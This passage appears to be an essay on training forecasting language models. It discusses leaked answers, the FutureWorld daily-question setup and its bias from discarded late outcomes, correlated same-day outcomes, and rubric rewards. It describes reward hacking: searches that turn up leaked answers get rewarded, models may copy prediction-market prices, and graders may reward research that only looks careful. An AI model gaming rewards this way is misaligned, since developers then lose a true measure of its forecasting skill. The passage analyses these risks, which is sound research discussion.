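Most of these projects train on past events because waiting for new ones takes too long. The post *OpenForecaster* says that a model forecasting real future events would get no useful feedback for at least several weeks. Training on past events brings back the problem of leaked answers and can make it worse. If a search turns up a leaked answer, the forecast gets a high reward, and training then makes similar searches more likely.

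Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, avoid leaks by asking 500 questions each evening about events due to resolve the next day. Over five days, an average of 36% had no answer by the scheduled time, and the software discarded them, leaving about 320 outcomes a day. If "no" answers take longer to appear than "yes" answers, discarding the late ones would teach the model to predict "yes" too often.

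Outcomes from a single day are also correlated. If every pair of questions had a correlation of 0.02, 320 outcomes would count as about 43 independent ones, and the model could learn that day's surprises as if they were general rules. A batch drawn from many months would contain more evidence.

Han and colleagues trained three small models for eight days and tested all nine daily checkpoints of each on the same 500 questions. Brier scores generally improved, but the researchers didn't block prediction-market sites, so the models may partly have learned to look up the price. Comparing each forecast with the market price when the forecast was made would show whether they had learned anything more.

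Developers can also avoid the wait by rewarding the research instead of the result. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), a second language model grades each stage of the forecaster's work against a list of criteria. These grades arrive immediately and contain no outcome noise, but they can reward research that looks careful without making the forecasts more accurate. Developers still need resolved questions to find out whether higher grades lead to more accurate forecasts.
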